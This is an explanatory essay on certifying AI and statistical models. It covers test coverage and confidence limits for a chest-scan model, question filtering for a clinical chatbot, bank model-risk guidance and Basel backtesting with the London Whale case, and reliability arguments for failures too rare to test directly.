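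Software testers deal with this by counting combinations. Here there are 12 pairs of scanner and age band, 20 of scanner and hospital, and 15 of age band and hospital, for a total of 47 pairs. A test set that contains 40 of these pairs covers 85% of them.

A test set can reach that figure without a single scan from one of the five hospitals. The missing hospital accounts for seven pairs (four with scanners and three with age bands), and the test set can contain the other 40. A certifier should therefore list the missing pairs next to the percentage.

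Combinations of three are harder to cover. Scanner, age band and hospital form 60 triples. With one hospital absent, the test includes at most 48 of them and may include as few as 16, because 16 well-chosen scans can produce all 40 remaining pairs. Even a test that covers all 47 pairs may contain only 20 of the 60 triples.

Some combinations never occur, and the certifier should remove them before counting. If each of the five hospitals owns only two of the four scanner types, ten of the scanner–hospital pairs don't exist and the total falls to 37. The count should also include only urgent scans, because a pair that appears only in harmless scans provides no evidence about whether the model misses urgent ones.

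These percentages count a combination as covered if even one scan includes it, and they don't measure how well the model handles it. They also depend on somebody having thought of the right factors. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube to drain the air, so many archived scans of collapsed lungs show the tube. A model could learn to recognise the tube and then miss untreated patients, whom the hospital most needs to find. A test set could cover every scanner, age band and hospital without exposing this flaw. A radiologist who looked through the scans that the model got right would be more likely to notice it.

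### Small groups, loose limits

Of the company's 3,000 urgent test scans, 150 came from portable machines. If the model missed none of those 150, the upper limit on its miss rate for portable scans would still be 2%, about three times the limit for all urgent scans, even though it missed 12 of the 3,000.

If the limits for ten groups of 150 scans must all hold at once, each group gets a tenth of the permitted 5% chance of error. With no misses in a group, the test then supports an upper limit on the miss rate of only about 3.5%. Lowering that limit to 2% again would take 263 scans per group without a miss.

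Finer divisions soon become useless. Dividing 3,000 urgent scans evenly among the 60 triples leaves 50 for each. Fifty scans without an error support a limit of 5.8% for one triple taken alone, or about 13% if all 60 limits must hold together. The certifier therefore has to choose a few groups in advance, preferably those where doctors have reason to expect trouble.

If a group has too few cases, the certifier can collect more, print the looser limit, or exclude the group and require the model to abstain on it. Collecting more may be slow. If one urgent scan in twenty comes from a portable machine, this hospital gets one portable scan every two days and needs 300 days to collect another 150. A statistical model could tighten the limit by using evidence from the other scans, but this would require assuming that portable scans resemble them, which is what the buyer wanted to find out.

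AIM-NASH also has few test images for some grades. One of PathAI's test sets had 633 images for scarring, but only 15 showed a liver with no scarring. Even if the model made no errors on those 15, the upper limit on its error rate for that stage would be 18%. EMA asked whether the model had learned enough about rare grades from its training images. PathAI answered that it had made altered copies of the training images and sampled rare grades more often, and it promised to collect more real cases once trials use the tool. Altered copies may help a model learn, but they don't add evidence about how it performs on new patients.

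*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* describes an emotion-recognition system that performed poorly for one group, which its overall result did not show. The system classifies a viewer's facial expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise for an art installation whose film changes in response. The first version came with accuracy figures but no record of the age, gender or race of the people in its images, so nobody could compare accuracy across groups. The developers added those labels and more images, rebuilt the model and tested it again.

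| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 68.2% |
| Female / male faces | 69.8% / 66.2% |
| Caucasian / Asian / African-American faces | almost 70% / 67% / 62% |
| People aged 70 and over | 45.6% |
| Blurred images | 54.9% |

Two of these results are below the 60% required overall, but the assessment found the demographic gaps acceptable in every category. The developers explained that they had found no more training images of people over 70, that older people are not the installation's main audience, and that the problem would have to be solved before the model was certified for any other use. This seems reasonable for an art installation, but the age limit belongs in the context of use. A certificate for viewers up to 69 would have been accurate and would not have misled a care home, as "68% accurate, fairness criteria met" would.

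The group labels were also estimates, which the developers produced with FairFace, a program that guesses age, gender and race from a photograph. Wrong labels mix the groups, which usually makes the gaps in accuracy between them look smaller. If the true accuracy were 45% for people over 70 and 68% for everyone else, and a third of the faces labelled "70+" belonged to younger people, the measured accuracy for the "70+" group would be about 53%. The system also scored above 66% on faces with head coverings, but the developers had simulated these by covering parts of ordinary photographs, which is weaker evidence than a test on photographs of people wearing a hijab or a cap.

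### Records, completeness and representativeness

Certifiers can look for gaps like these only if somebody recorded where the data came from. A common way to record this is a datasheet, a questionnaire that AI researchers borrowed from the electronics industry. It covers why a dataset was assembled, what it contains, how it was collected and labelled, and which uses it suits. In its draft, FDA asks for much the same information about test data, plus two items that a buyer should look for. The company must explain how it kept the test data separate from the development data, for example by taking the test data from another health system. It must also describe the reference method that supplied the correct answers and its reliability.

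Knowing where a model's training data came from helps predict which cases will be scarce in it. AIM-NASH's developers trained the part that recognises fat, inflammation and ballooning on 6,227 images from six MASH trials. Two of those trials supplied 75% of the images, and both admitted only patients with severe scarring or cirrhosis, so probably few of the images show livers without scarring.

Even the counts depend on who did the labelling. In the full set of 6,227 images, only 10 have the highest grade for fat, but a subset of 1,530 images, which PathAI used to train the scoring part, has 209. The difference may be because about a quarter of the full set had no grade, and different pathologists may also have graded the subset. A certifier who used only the full set's counts would have concluded that the highest grade was almost absent.

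In the European Union, Article 10 of the AI Act makes some of this a legal requirement for high-risk systems. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Providers must look for biases that could harm people, and identify gaps in the data and ways to fill them. They must also take account of the place and setting where people will use the system, which for the chest-scan model would mean this hospital's scanners and patients.

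Article 10 contains no numbers, so two competent assessors could disagree about whether 150 portable scans are "sufficiently representative". The Act leaves such details to European standards, which were still unfinished when *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* appeared. Meanwhile, a certifier can make the requirement concrete by listing the groups, the number of urgent scans in each and the limit each number supports.

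The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning distinguishes between complete and representative datasets. It starts from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. For a camera that looks for runways, these could include distance, approach angle, light and weather. A dataset is complete if it sufficiently covers that whole domain, and representative if its key characteristics occur in similar proportions to those in real operation.

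The two properties conflict. A random sample of the hospital's scans is representative but contains few portable ones. A test set with 1,500 fixed and 1,500 portable urgent scans has plenty of both, but in the wrong proportions. If the model misses 5 of the fixed and 30 of the portable scans, the raw miss rate is 1.2%, almost three times the rate to expect at a hospital where portable machines take 5% of urgent scans. The certifier can correct this by weighting each type's miss rate by its share of the hospital's urgent scans, which gives 0.4%. A buyer with a different share can redo the calculation if the certificate states both rates.

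The inspection company TÜV Austria makes the population part of the certification test itself. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, describe the audit catalogue that it has developed since 2019 with researchers at the University of Linz and has applied to AI systems already in use. The catalogue has three core requirements:

- a precise statistical definition of the application domain;
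- minimum performance levels that depend on the risk;
- a statistical test of those levels on independent samples from that domain.

A practical test of such a definition is whether someone could draw a random case from it. "Adult chest scans" fails because nobody has a list of them all. "Every chest scan of an adult that these five hospitals archived between January and June" passes, and it also fixes the proportions of scanners, ages and diseases.

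Schweighofer and colleagues report that the common pitfalls in their audits include inadequate domain definitions and data leakage, in which information from the test reaches the model during development. For example, if scans of the same patient end up in both the training and the test data, the model would do better in the test than on new patients.

The more narrowly the domain is defined, the fewer buyers can use the certificate. A sixth hospital would be outside the domain even if its scanners and patients were almost identical to those at the first five. The certifier could widen the domain by drawing hospitals at random from a national list and then drawing patients within each one. But five hospitals would be a small sample, however many patients each has. Even if the model worked well at all five, the formula for a clean run would give a 95% confidence upper limit of 45% on the share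 of listed hospitals where it works badly.

For the chest-scan model, the second line of the certificate could now read:

- **Data and questions covered:** whether a chest scan of an adult shows one of the listed urgent findings, at the five named hospitals and on the four named scanner types. The 0.65% limit assumes that portable machines take 5% of urgent scans. For portable scans alone the limit is 3.5%, one of ten group limits that hold together with 95% confidence. Children and other scanner types are not covered, and the model must return their scans to the ordinary queue.

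### Which questions a language model may answer

The chest-scan model answers one fixed question. A language model accepts whatever the user types, so its certificate has to describe questions as well as data. Suppose the company adds a chat window where doctors can ask about a scan, and its engineers write 1,000 test questions, most of them versions of "Is there a collapsed lung?" The test results would be of little use to a doctor who asks whether a shadow has grown since March, or whether it is safe to send the patient home.

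A better test would use real questions. The company could record 2,000 questions that doctors type during a trial in which nobody acts on the answers. Two radiologists would then separately sort the questions into types, so that their disagreements show which types are unclear. The types might include questions about whether a finding is present, whether it has changed, and what to do next. Follow-up questions such as "And on the left?" make no sense alone, so the testers have to keep whole conversations together.

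The sorted questions can also be used to estimate what share of future questions will be of types missing from the sample. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It divides the number of types that occurred exactly once by the total number of questions. If 40 types occurred once among the 2,000 questions, about 2% of future questions will be of types not in the sample. The estimate assumes that doctors keep asking the same mix of questions. It also depends on how finely the radiologists sorted the questions, because putting them all in a single type called "questions about the scan" would make coverage look perfect.

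Next, the certifier draws test questions at random from each type and calculates a separate error limit for each. Rare but dangerous types need extra questions. If 3% of questions concern drug doses, a random sample of 300 contains about nine of them. Even if the model answers all nine correctly, the upper limit on its error rate for dose questions is still 28%. The certifier can collect more dose questions or leave that type off the list.

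The model then has to refuse every question that is not on the list, and the filter that screens the questions makes errors too. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 questions are on the list, and the filter wrongly refuses 2% of these and wrongly admits 5% of the other 100. The model then answers 887 questions, including five for which the certificate sets no error limit. If the error rate on listed questions is at its limit of 1% and all five of those answers are wrong, the error rate among the answered questions is about 1.6%. A certificate based on tests of the answers but not the filter would give the rate as 1%.

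Users will also reword questions that the model refuses. If it refuses to answer "Can I discharge this patient?", a doctor may ask, "Is there anything on this scan that should stop me discharging the patient?" The list includes questions about findings but not requests for advice. The second question looks like one about findings, but the doctor may treat the answer as advice. Testers should therefore include rewordings of refused questions, and the radiologists have to classify each one by what the doctor will do with the answer.

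Regulators have not settled how to describe such a range of questions. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on the possible benefits and what it calls the "unique risks" of generative AI in patient care (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes the approach under discussion as "competency-based". If a competency is a kind of task that the device must be shown to perform, a list of competencies would resemble the list of question types here, and its value would depend on how closely the tested tasks match what doctors ask. Such a list may be feasible for the company's chat window, because doctors use it for one purpose and the filter can refuse other questions. It is much less clear that anyone could write one for a general-purpose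 assistant.

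## The banks' approach: approval for a use and continuing independent challenge

The certificates described so far rest on tests run before the buyer began to rely on the model. Bank supervisors and banks' own validators don't think such tests are enough. A bank approves one use of a model rather than certifying it permanently. It limits that use, watches the results, and pays people who did not build the model to keep looking for faults. This is called model risk management, and American banks have worked under joint official guidance on it since 2011.

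The current text is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued in April 2026 by the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The agencies say that similar models at two banks may carry different risks, and that even an accurate model is dangerous if misapplied. If they are right, no outside certifier can approve a credit model for every bank, for much the same reason that the 0.65% limit on missed scans did not carry over to a hospital with more portable scanners.

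### One credit model, from inventory to audit

Suppose a bank with $80 billion in assets builds a model that estimates how likely an applicant for a personal loan is to default within a year. The bank makes about 25,000 such loans a year, worth $300 million in total.

The bank first records the model in its inventory, a list of every model in use or under development. The entry gives the model's owner, version, inputs and purpose. It should also show that a second model uses the first one's estimates to calculate how much money to set aside for bad loans. If those estimates are too low, the bank both lends too much and reserves too little, which is why the agencies recommend assessing models together as well as individually.

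The bank then assigns the model a risk tier. The agencies define materiality as a combination of the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business depends on its output. They treat complexity, shaky assumptions and poor data separately, as inherent risk. The credit model goes in the top tier. A model that predicts how many customers will visit a branch on Friday may count as immaterial, in which case the bank only has to list it and watch for changes that would make it material.

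A top-tier model gets a full validation of its design, data and results. When reviewing the design, the validators would probably raise a problem that affects most credit models. A bank sees repayments only from people it lent to, so the model has no direct data on how the applicants it used to turn down would have repaid. If the bank now wants to lend to some of them, the model can only extrapolate from past borrowers. Where validators cannot understand how a complicated model reaches its results, the agencies suggest comparing it with other models or using measures of interpretability.

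Suppose the developers trained the model on loans from 2020 and 2021. Government relief payments helped many borrowers keep up their repayments in those years, so a model trained only on those loans would predict too few defaults in later years. The validators would ask for older loans in the training data and a test on loans from a later year.

For the results, they compare predictions with what borrowers actually did:

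| Predicted chance of default | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 104 |
| 2% | 10,000 | 200 | 212 |
| 4% | 5,000 | 200 | 270 |

Chance easily explains the small differences at 1% and 2%. At 4% there are 70 more defaults than predicted, about five standard deviations, so bad luck with individual borrowers is not a plausible explanation. The validators have to find out whether a shock that hit many borrowers at once, such as a rise in unemployment, explains the excess. Someone who looked only at the total (586 defaults against a predicted 500) might raise every estimate by 17%, which would be wrong for four fifths of the borrowers.

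The committee that decides on the model can approve it with conditions. For example, it could approve the model for loans of up to $20,000 to applicants with a predicted risk below 3%, send riskier applicants to a human underwriter, and forbid its use for small businesses. Or it could approve the model for the riskier applicants too and add an overlay, a manual correction that raises the 4% estimates to 5.4% until the developers have fixed the model. If the business needs the model before validation is finished, the agencies accept its use with tighter limits or closer monitoring.

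Once the model is running, the bank keeps comparing predictions with outcomes. Because defaults within a year take a year to count, the bank also tracks earlier signs, such as the share of borrowers who miss one of their first three payments. It helps to decide beforehand what the bank will do if the predictions are off. For example, if defaults run 20% above the forecast for two quarters, the bank might stop using the model for applicants with a predicted default risk above 2% until the validators have reviewed it again.

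Validators also review the model again when developers change it or someone wants to use it for another purpose. If the car-loan department wants it, the bank should treat that as a new use, because people may keep paying for the car that takes them to work after they have stopped paying their other debts. The lender can also repossess the car.

Internal auditors then check whether all this happens, but they don't repeat the validation. They might find a spreadsheet that a lending manager built privately and never listed, or a serious fault that the validators reported two years ago and nobody fixed.

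The agencies call the critical analysis in this cycle "effective challenge". The people who do it need the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the standing to get them corrected.

### The Basel test: counting bad days

Models of trading risk can be checked sooner than credit models, because the bank learns every evening how much it made or lost. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, allowed banks to use their own models to calculate their capital for trading losses. Capital here means the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. In return, the committee required banks to test their models against daily results.

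The model has to produce a daily "value at risk", a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. If the figure is $10 million and the bank loses $12 million, that day is an exception. Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, a correct model averages 2.5 exceptions. The supervisor counts them and adjusts a multiplier:

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier under the 1996 rules |
|---|---|---|
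| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 |

The bank's capital for trading losses was normally this multiplier times its average value at risk over the previous 60 days, recalculated for a ten-day holding period. A bank in the green zone with an average of $20 million needed $60 million in capital. Seven exceptions raised that to $73 million, and ten raised it to $80 million. A bank in the yellow zone could argue that a freak market movement had caused the exceptions, but the burden of proof was on the bank. In the red zone, the supervisor presumed that the model was wrong.

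Under the committee's later rules, the multiplier starts at 1.5 and can rise to 2, and it applies to a different measure of loss. The rules also test each trading desk separately, so one desk can lose its approval while another keeps it. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year has to stop using its model for capital and switch to the supervisors' standard formula.

The formula that gave the limit on missed scans also gives the chance of each zone:

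| Share of days on which losses really stay within the figure | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (a correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

A correct model therefore leaves the green zone about 11% of the time. A model whose true coverage is 98%, and which therefore has twice as many exceptions as it should, stays green about 44% of the time. With 250 days of data, the committee could reduce one of these errors only by increasing the other. Over 1,000 days, a rule that tolerated 14 exceptions would wrongly flag a correct model about 8% of the time and miss the 98% model about 10% of the time. But 1,000 trading days is about four years, which is a long time to leave a bad model in use, and the bank would probably have replaced it by then.

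A green result is much weaker evidence than the upper limit on the hospital's certificate. Four exceptions in 250 days give a 95% upper limit of 3.6% on the exception rate, far above the 1% the bank claims. To demonstrate 1% by the hospital's standard, the bank would need 299 days without an exception, which even a correct model would rarely achieve. The Basel test therefore shows only whether the results are compatible with the bank's claim. Supervisors can accept this partly because the multiplier leaves a wide margin for a model that is somewhat wrong.

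Counting exceptions has other weaknesses. A loss of $11 million and a loss of $1 billion each count as one exception. A bank can also avoid exceptions by overstating its value at risk, if it prefers holding extra capital to explaining exceptions to its supervisor. *Do Banks Overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) examined 7,354 trading days at the six largest Canadian banks and found two exceptions, where correct models would have produced about 74. All six banks would easily pass a test that counts exceptions, even though their value-at-risk figures were poor estimates of the risk.

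### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The trades were made by the Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits. Rival traders called the trader responsible the London Whale because the positions were so large. When the trouble started, JPMorgan had a model validation unit, risk limits and resident government examiners, and the 2011 guidance had been out for nine months.

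In January 2012 the office exceeded its limit on value at risk and caused the whole bank to exceed its own limit. A member of the office's staff had been developing a new model that gave lower figures. The bank's Model Review Group approved it at the end of the month, and the office's value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach. The traders then enlarged their positions.

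JPMorgan's own task force reported on the review in January 2013. The developer had never built a value-at-risk model before. The calculation used a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. The reviewers noticed this but approved the model because they expected the office to automate the process, which it did not do. They also accepted only limited testing against past results. The office had pressed them to work quickly, and the task force found some evidence that they hurried. The bank later discovered that one spreadsheet mistakenly divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved the result and made markets look calmer than they were.

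On 10 May the bank went back to the old model and corrected the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

A proper test on past results would very likely have stopped the new model. If the old figure was about right and daily results followed a normal curve, halving the figure would raise the share of days with losses above it from 1% to about 12%. That would mean about 30 exceptions over 250 past days, three times the number that puts a model in the red zone.

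The reviewers had enough expertise to spot the spreadsheets, so the weakness was more likely that they lacked authority or were unwilling to delay an office that badly wanted a lower number. They also attached a condition to the approval without making sure anything would happen if the office ignored it. The examiners didn't catch the problem either. A US Senate subcommittee reported in March 2013 that the OCC had received notice of the breaches and the new model and had raised no questions at the time.

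The faulty model was only one cause of the losses. According to the subcommittee, the office breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and managers mostly let it continue. Judging validation only by a famous failure would also be unfair, because nobody publishes the losses that validators prevented. But the case shows that a bank whose written procedures cover every stage of the cycle can still approve a bad model within weeks when a powerful department wants it.

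### What the United States changed in 2026

The 2011 guidance is usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) introduced to its supervisors. The new guidance keeps the cycle of inventory, validation and monitoring, but it is looser in several ways and applies to fewer banks.

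According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the Federal Reserve and the OCC originally set no minimum bank size for the guidance, while the FDIC set a $1 billion minimum when it adopted the guidance in 2017. The agencies now expect the guidance to matter mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with many complex models may still need it.

In 2011 the agencies called for a review of each model at least once a year, but in 2026 they left the timing to each bank. They also asked in 2011 for validators with no stake in whether the model passes. They still list independence as part of effective challenge, but they now add that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour rather than on the bank's organisational structure. That looks optimistic after the London Whale, because a reviewer who reports to the head of the trading desk may not stay rigorous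 for long.

They also narrowed the definition of model risk from adverse consequences in general to adverse *financial* consequences. If the credit model wrongly rejects thousands of reliable applicants from one town, the applicants lose much more than the bank, which loses only a little profit. Other laws may protect the applicants, but a validator who followed only the new definition could treat the fault as minor.

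The agencies also stated that failure to follow the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism. FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) words this slightly differently, stating that non-compliance "alone" will not. A footnote to the guidance still allows action against illegal, unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model management. So an examiner who finds that nobody validated the $300 million credit model can't simply cite the guidance and would presumably have to show that the omission endangers the bank.

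The most disputed change is that the new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text, code or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that both are excluded because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, gave a further reason in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026). She said that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that new technology may need a different approach.

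The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old rules fitted language models badly but objects to removing them without a replacement. SR 11-7 gave each model an owner and a validator, but when several agents work in a chain, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input, and it may be unclear who answers for the result. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, tells banks that their generative systems still need validation and that the legal basis is now consumer protection law and the rules on outside suppliers. It also cites the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, who wants decisions made with generative AI to be controlled, precise, explainable and replicable, and thinks current systems struggle with all four.

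Because of this exclusion, the guidance would stop applying if the bank replaced its credit model with a language model that reads each applicant's bank statements and estimates the risk, even though the new system would be harder to validate. The OCC's own report, quoted in the law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), lists poor explainability and unsettled validation methods among the problems of advanced AI.

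In April the agencies promised a public request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, "in the near future". It was still only a plan on 9 July, when the consulting firm CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. In November they extended a separate consultation on outside suppliers, announced in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

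Bank examiners had already begun to ask about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters. On 4 November, OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the term a recent executive order uses in place of "artificial intelligence". The framework advises them to consider the consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people supervise it, rather than how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can move money may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal memos. For riskier uses, examiners may look for less autonomy and more independent validation.

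The OCC's framework creates no new expectations for banks (Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). An OCC examiner can therefore ask how a bank validated its lending agent, but the bank has no official standard for a good answer. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group is giving them their own list of questions, documents and risk tiers (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). A group of state attorneys general wants Congress to reverse the federal agencies' direction (Pape, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, 2026).

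### Britain and Canada kept AI inside

British and Canadian supervisors made the opposite choice. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority published its statement SS1/23 in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. It applies to banks permitted to calculate capital with their own models. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. The statement does not exempt generative AI, and it makes one senior manager accountable for the whole framework.

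Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions went further with its guideline E-23, completed in September 2025. The guideline covers insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning. If a Canadian bank replaced the credit model with a language model, it would still have to add the new model to its inventory, rate its risk and have somebody review it.

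| | US, SR 11-7 | US, SR 26-2 | UK, SS1/23 | Canada, E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2011 to April 2026 | Since April 2026 | Since May 2024 | From May 2027 |
| Institutions | Banks of any size at two agencies, above $1 billion at the FDIC | Mostly banks above $30 billion | Banks that use their own models for capital | All federally regulated institutions, including insurers |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded | Not excluded | Included with other AI |

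All four are guidance rather than statute, and supervisors can adapt them to the size of the institution. The British and Canadian texts avoid the strange result of giving harder models less official scrutiny. It is less certain whether banks can meaningfully validate a large language model under them. Canada's guideline has not taken effect yet, so there is little experience to judge by.

### Without a bank's data, capital and examiners

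A hospital that copied the banks would lack some of the things that make their system work, but this hospital would have better outcome data than a lender. Its radiologists eventually read every scan, including those the model did not flag, so it learns about a missed clot within hours or days. A bank waits a year for a default and never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. An employer that screens job applicants with a model also never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. The hospital would have the same problem if its radiologists stopped reading the scans that the model did not flag.

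Capital is harder to replace in a hospital. When a trading model fails, the bank's shareholders normally take the first losses, and the Basel multiplier makes the bank hold more capital as the exceptions mount. A failure of the chest-scan model harms the patient, and a reserve fund can't make up for the delay in treatment. The nearest equivalent is spare radiologist time. Suppose the hospital guarantees that a radiologist opens every unflagged scan within four hours, and that more than ten misses in a quarter cut this to one hour. With about 900 urgent scans a quarter, a model exactly at its certified miss-rate limit of 0.65% would trigger the stricter rule less than 4% of the time, and a model with twice that miss rate would trigger it about 62% of the time. Shorter waits cost the hospital money, so it would have a reason to complain to the company, and patients would have some protection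 in the meantime.

Examiners have a legal right to enter a bank and read its records, including the validators' criticisms, whereas nobody visits the hospital to ask who approved its alarm threshold. This advantage may be shrinking in the United States. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that, because of the risks from AI, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

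A large bank can also pay a department of validators, while this hospital cannot spare even one. Banks have a partial answer to that, because they too buy models whose code the seller keeps secret. The agencies allow outside parties to validate such products, but they still expect the bank to understand the model and to compare its output with its own results. The hospital could divide the work in the same way. One certifier would review the design and the training data on behalf of all the buyers, and each hospital would check the outcomes on its own patients and decide what the model may do there. The certificate would then supply most of the evidence, and the hospital would still have to give its own approval:

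- **Evidence (on the certificate):** the certifier's test of the frozen version on 3,000 urgent scans, and a review of the design and training data by two validators who had no part in building or selling the model. Hospitals that use the model may inspect the records.
- **Approval (by the hospital):** for ordering the queue only. In a silent trial the model missed none of 150 urgent scans. No unflagged scan waits more than four hours, or one hour after a quarter with more than ten misses. A new version, scanner or alarm threshold needs a new approval.

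## Certifying through a reasoned case when failures are too rare to test

Urgent patients have two layers of protection under the hospital's approval. If the chest-scan model misses an urgent scan, a timer still brings it to a radiologist within four hours. The most dangerous event is a double failure, in which the model misses the scan and the timer doesn't work, because the scan may then go unread overnight. Suppose the hospital will accept a double failure for at most one urgent scan in 100,000, or about one patient in 27 years. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone, the certifier would need about 300,000 urgent scans without a double failure, which this hospital would take 82 years to produce.

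Safety engineers have the same difficulty with aircraft, nuclear reactors and railways, where a single failure can kill. They test as much as they can, but they also ask for a written argument that combines the test results with other evidence, such as the design of a backup system or a mathematical proof.

### How long direct testing would take

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. If the cars occasionally kill someone, estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for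 the same hundred cars. Injuries and minor crashes are more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that self-driving cars cause no more of them than human drivers do.

A fleet of 2,500 cars on the same schedule could cover the 275 million miles in six months. But a company with that many cars on the road is probably already carrying the public, so the evidence would arrive after the decision it was meant to support.

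Aviation sets a harder target of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours for a large passenger aircraft. Such a strict target is reasonable because each aircraft has many critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a critical system that only just meets the target still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

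Some failures are too rare to measure directly by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years on average for it to fail. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

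Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the same calculation gives 16 days of testing. The chest-scan model benefits somewhat from this exception, because a computer can process years of archived scans quickly. But somebody has to supply the correct answer for each scan, and the archive contains no evidence about the timer.

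Cheaper computing has made long simulated tests possible for many other systems. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also reject the idea, which others had attributed to them, that one numerical limit applies to all software. How much a tester can demonstrate depends on the system and the budget.

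### What earlier evidence can add

By the time a car reaches a road test, engineers have already reviewed its design and run simulations. Bayesian statistics can take this earlier evidence into account. The assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the road test, then updates those probabilities with the results. But hardly anyone can defend a probability for every possible rate, and when a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the probabilities chosen before the test.

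Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for less. The assessor states only what they can defend, and the method assumes the worst about the rest. Their main example works like this:

1. Before road testing, the assessor is 90% sure that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver.
2. The method treats this 90% as a car exactly 100 times safer. It treats the other 10% as a car barely deadlier than a human driver, because a test has most trouble exposing an unsafe car of that kind. The odds that the car is safe enough start at 9 to 1.
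3. The car drives 69 million miles without a death. The safer car would manage this 99% of the time and the deadlier one 47% of the time.
4. The odds rise to 9 × 0.99 / 0.47, or about 19 to 1, which is a probability of 95%.

The hospital's certifier could use the same method for the timer. Suppose the timer may fail for at most one overdue scan in 1,000, and the certifier starts out believing that it fails for at most one in 100,000.

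| Starting belief | Miles without a death | Timer tests without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | 275 million | 2,995 |
| 90% sure of the stricter rate | 69 million | 755 |
| 10% sure of the stricter rate | 476 million | 5,191 |

In the top row, 95% is a confidence level, while in the other two rows it is the probability that the claim is true, given the starting belief.

A strong starting belief saves three quarters of the testing, so the assessor has to justify it. A good track record is rarely enough. If a company's last ten products all met their targets and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11/12 chance that the next one will, which leaves an 8% chance that it won't. Zhao and colleagues expect the belief to come mainly from simple safety systems that don't use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a stop. Engineers can verify those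 by conventional means. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) similarly argues that nobody can expect the driving software itself to be free of faults, because it relies on machine learning. For the hospital, a starting belief of 90% may be reasonable for a timer of a few dozen lines of code, but it would be hard to defend for the neural network.

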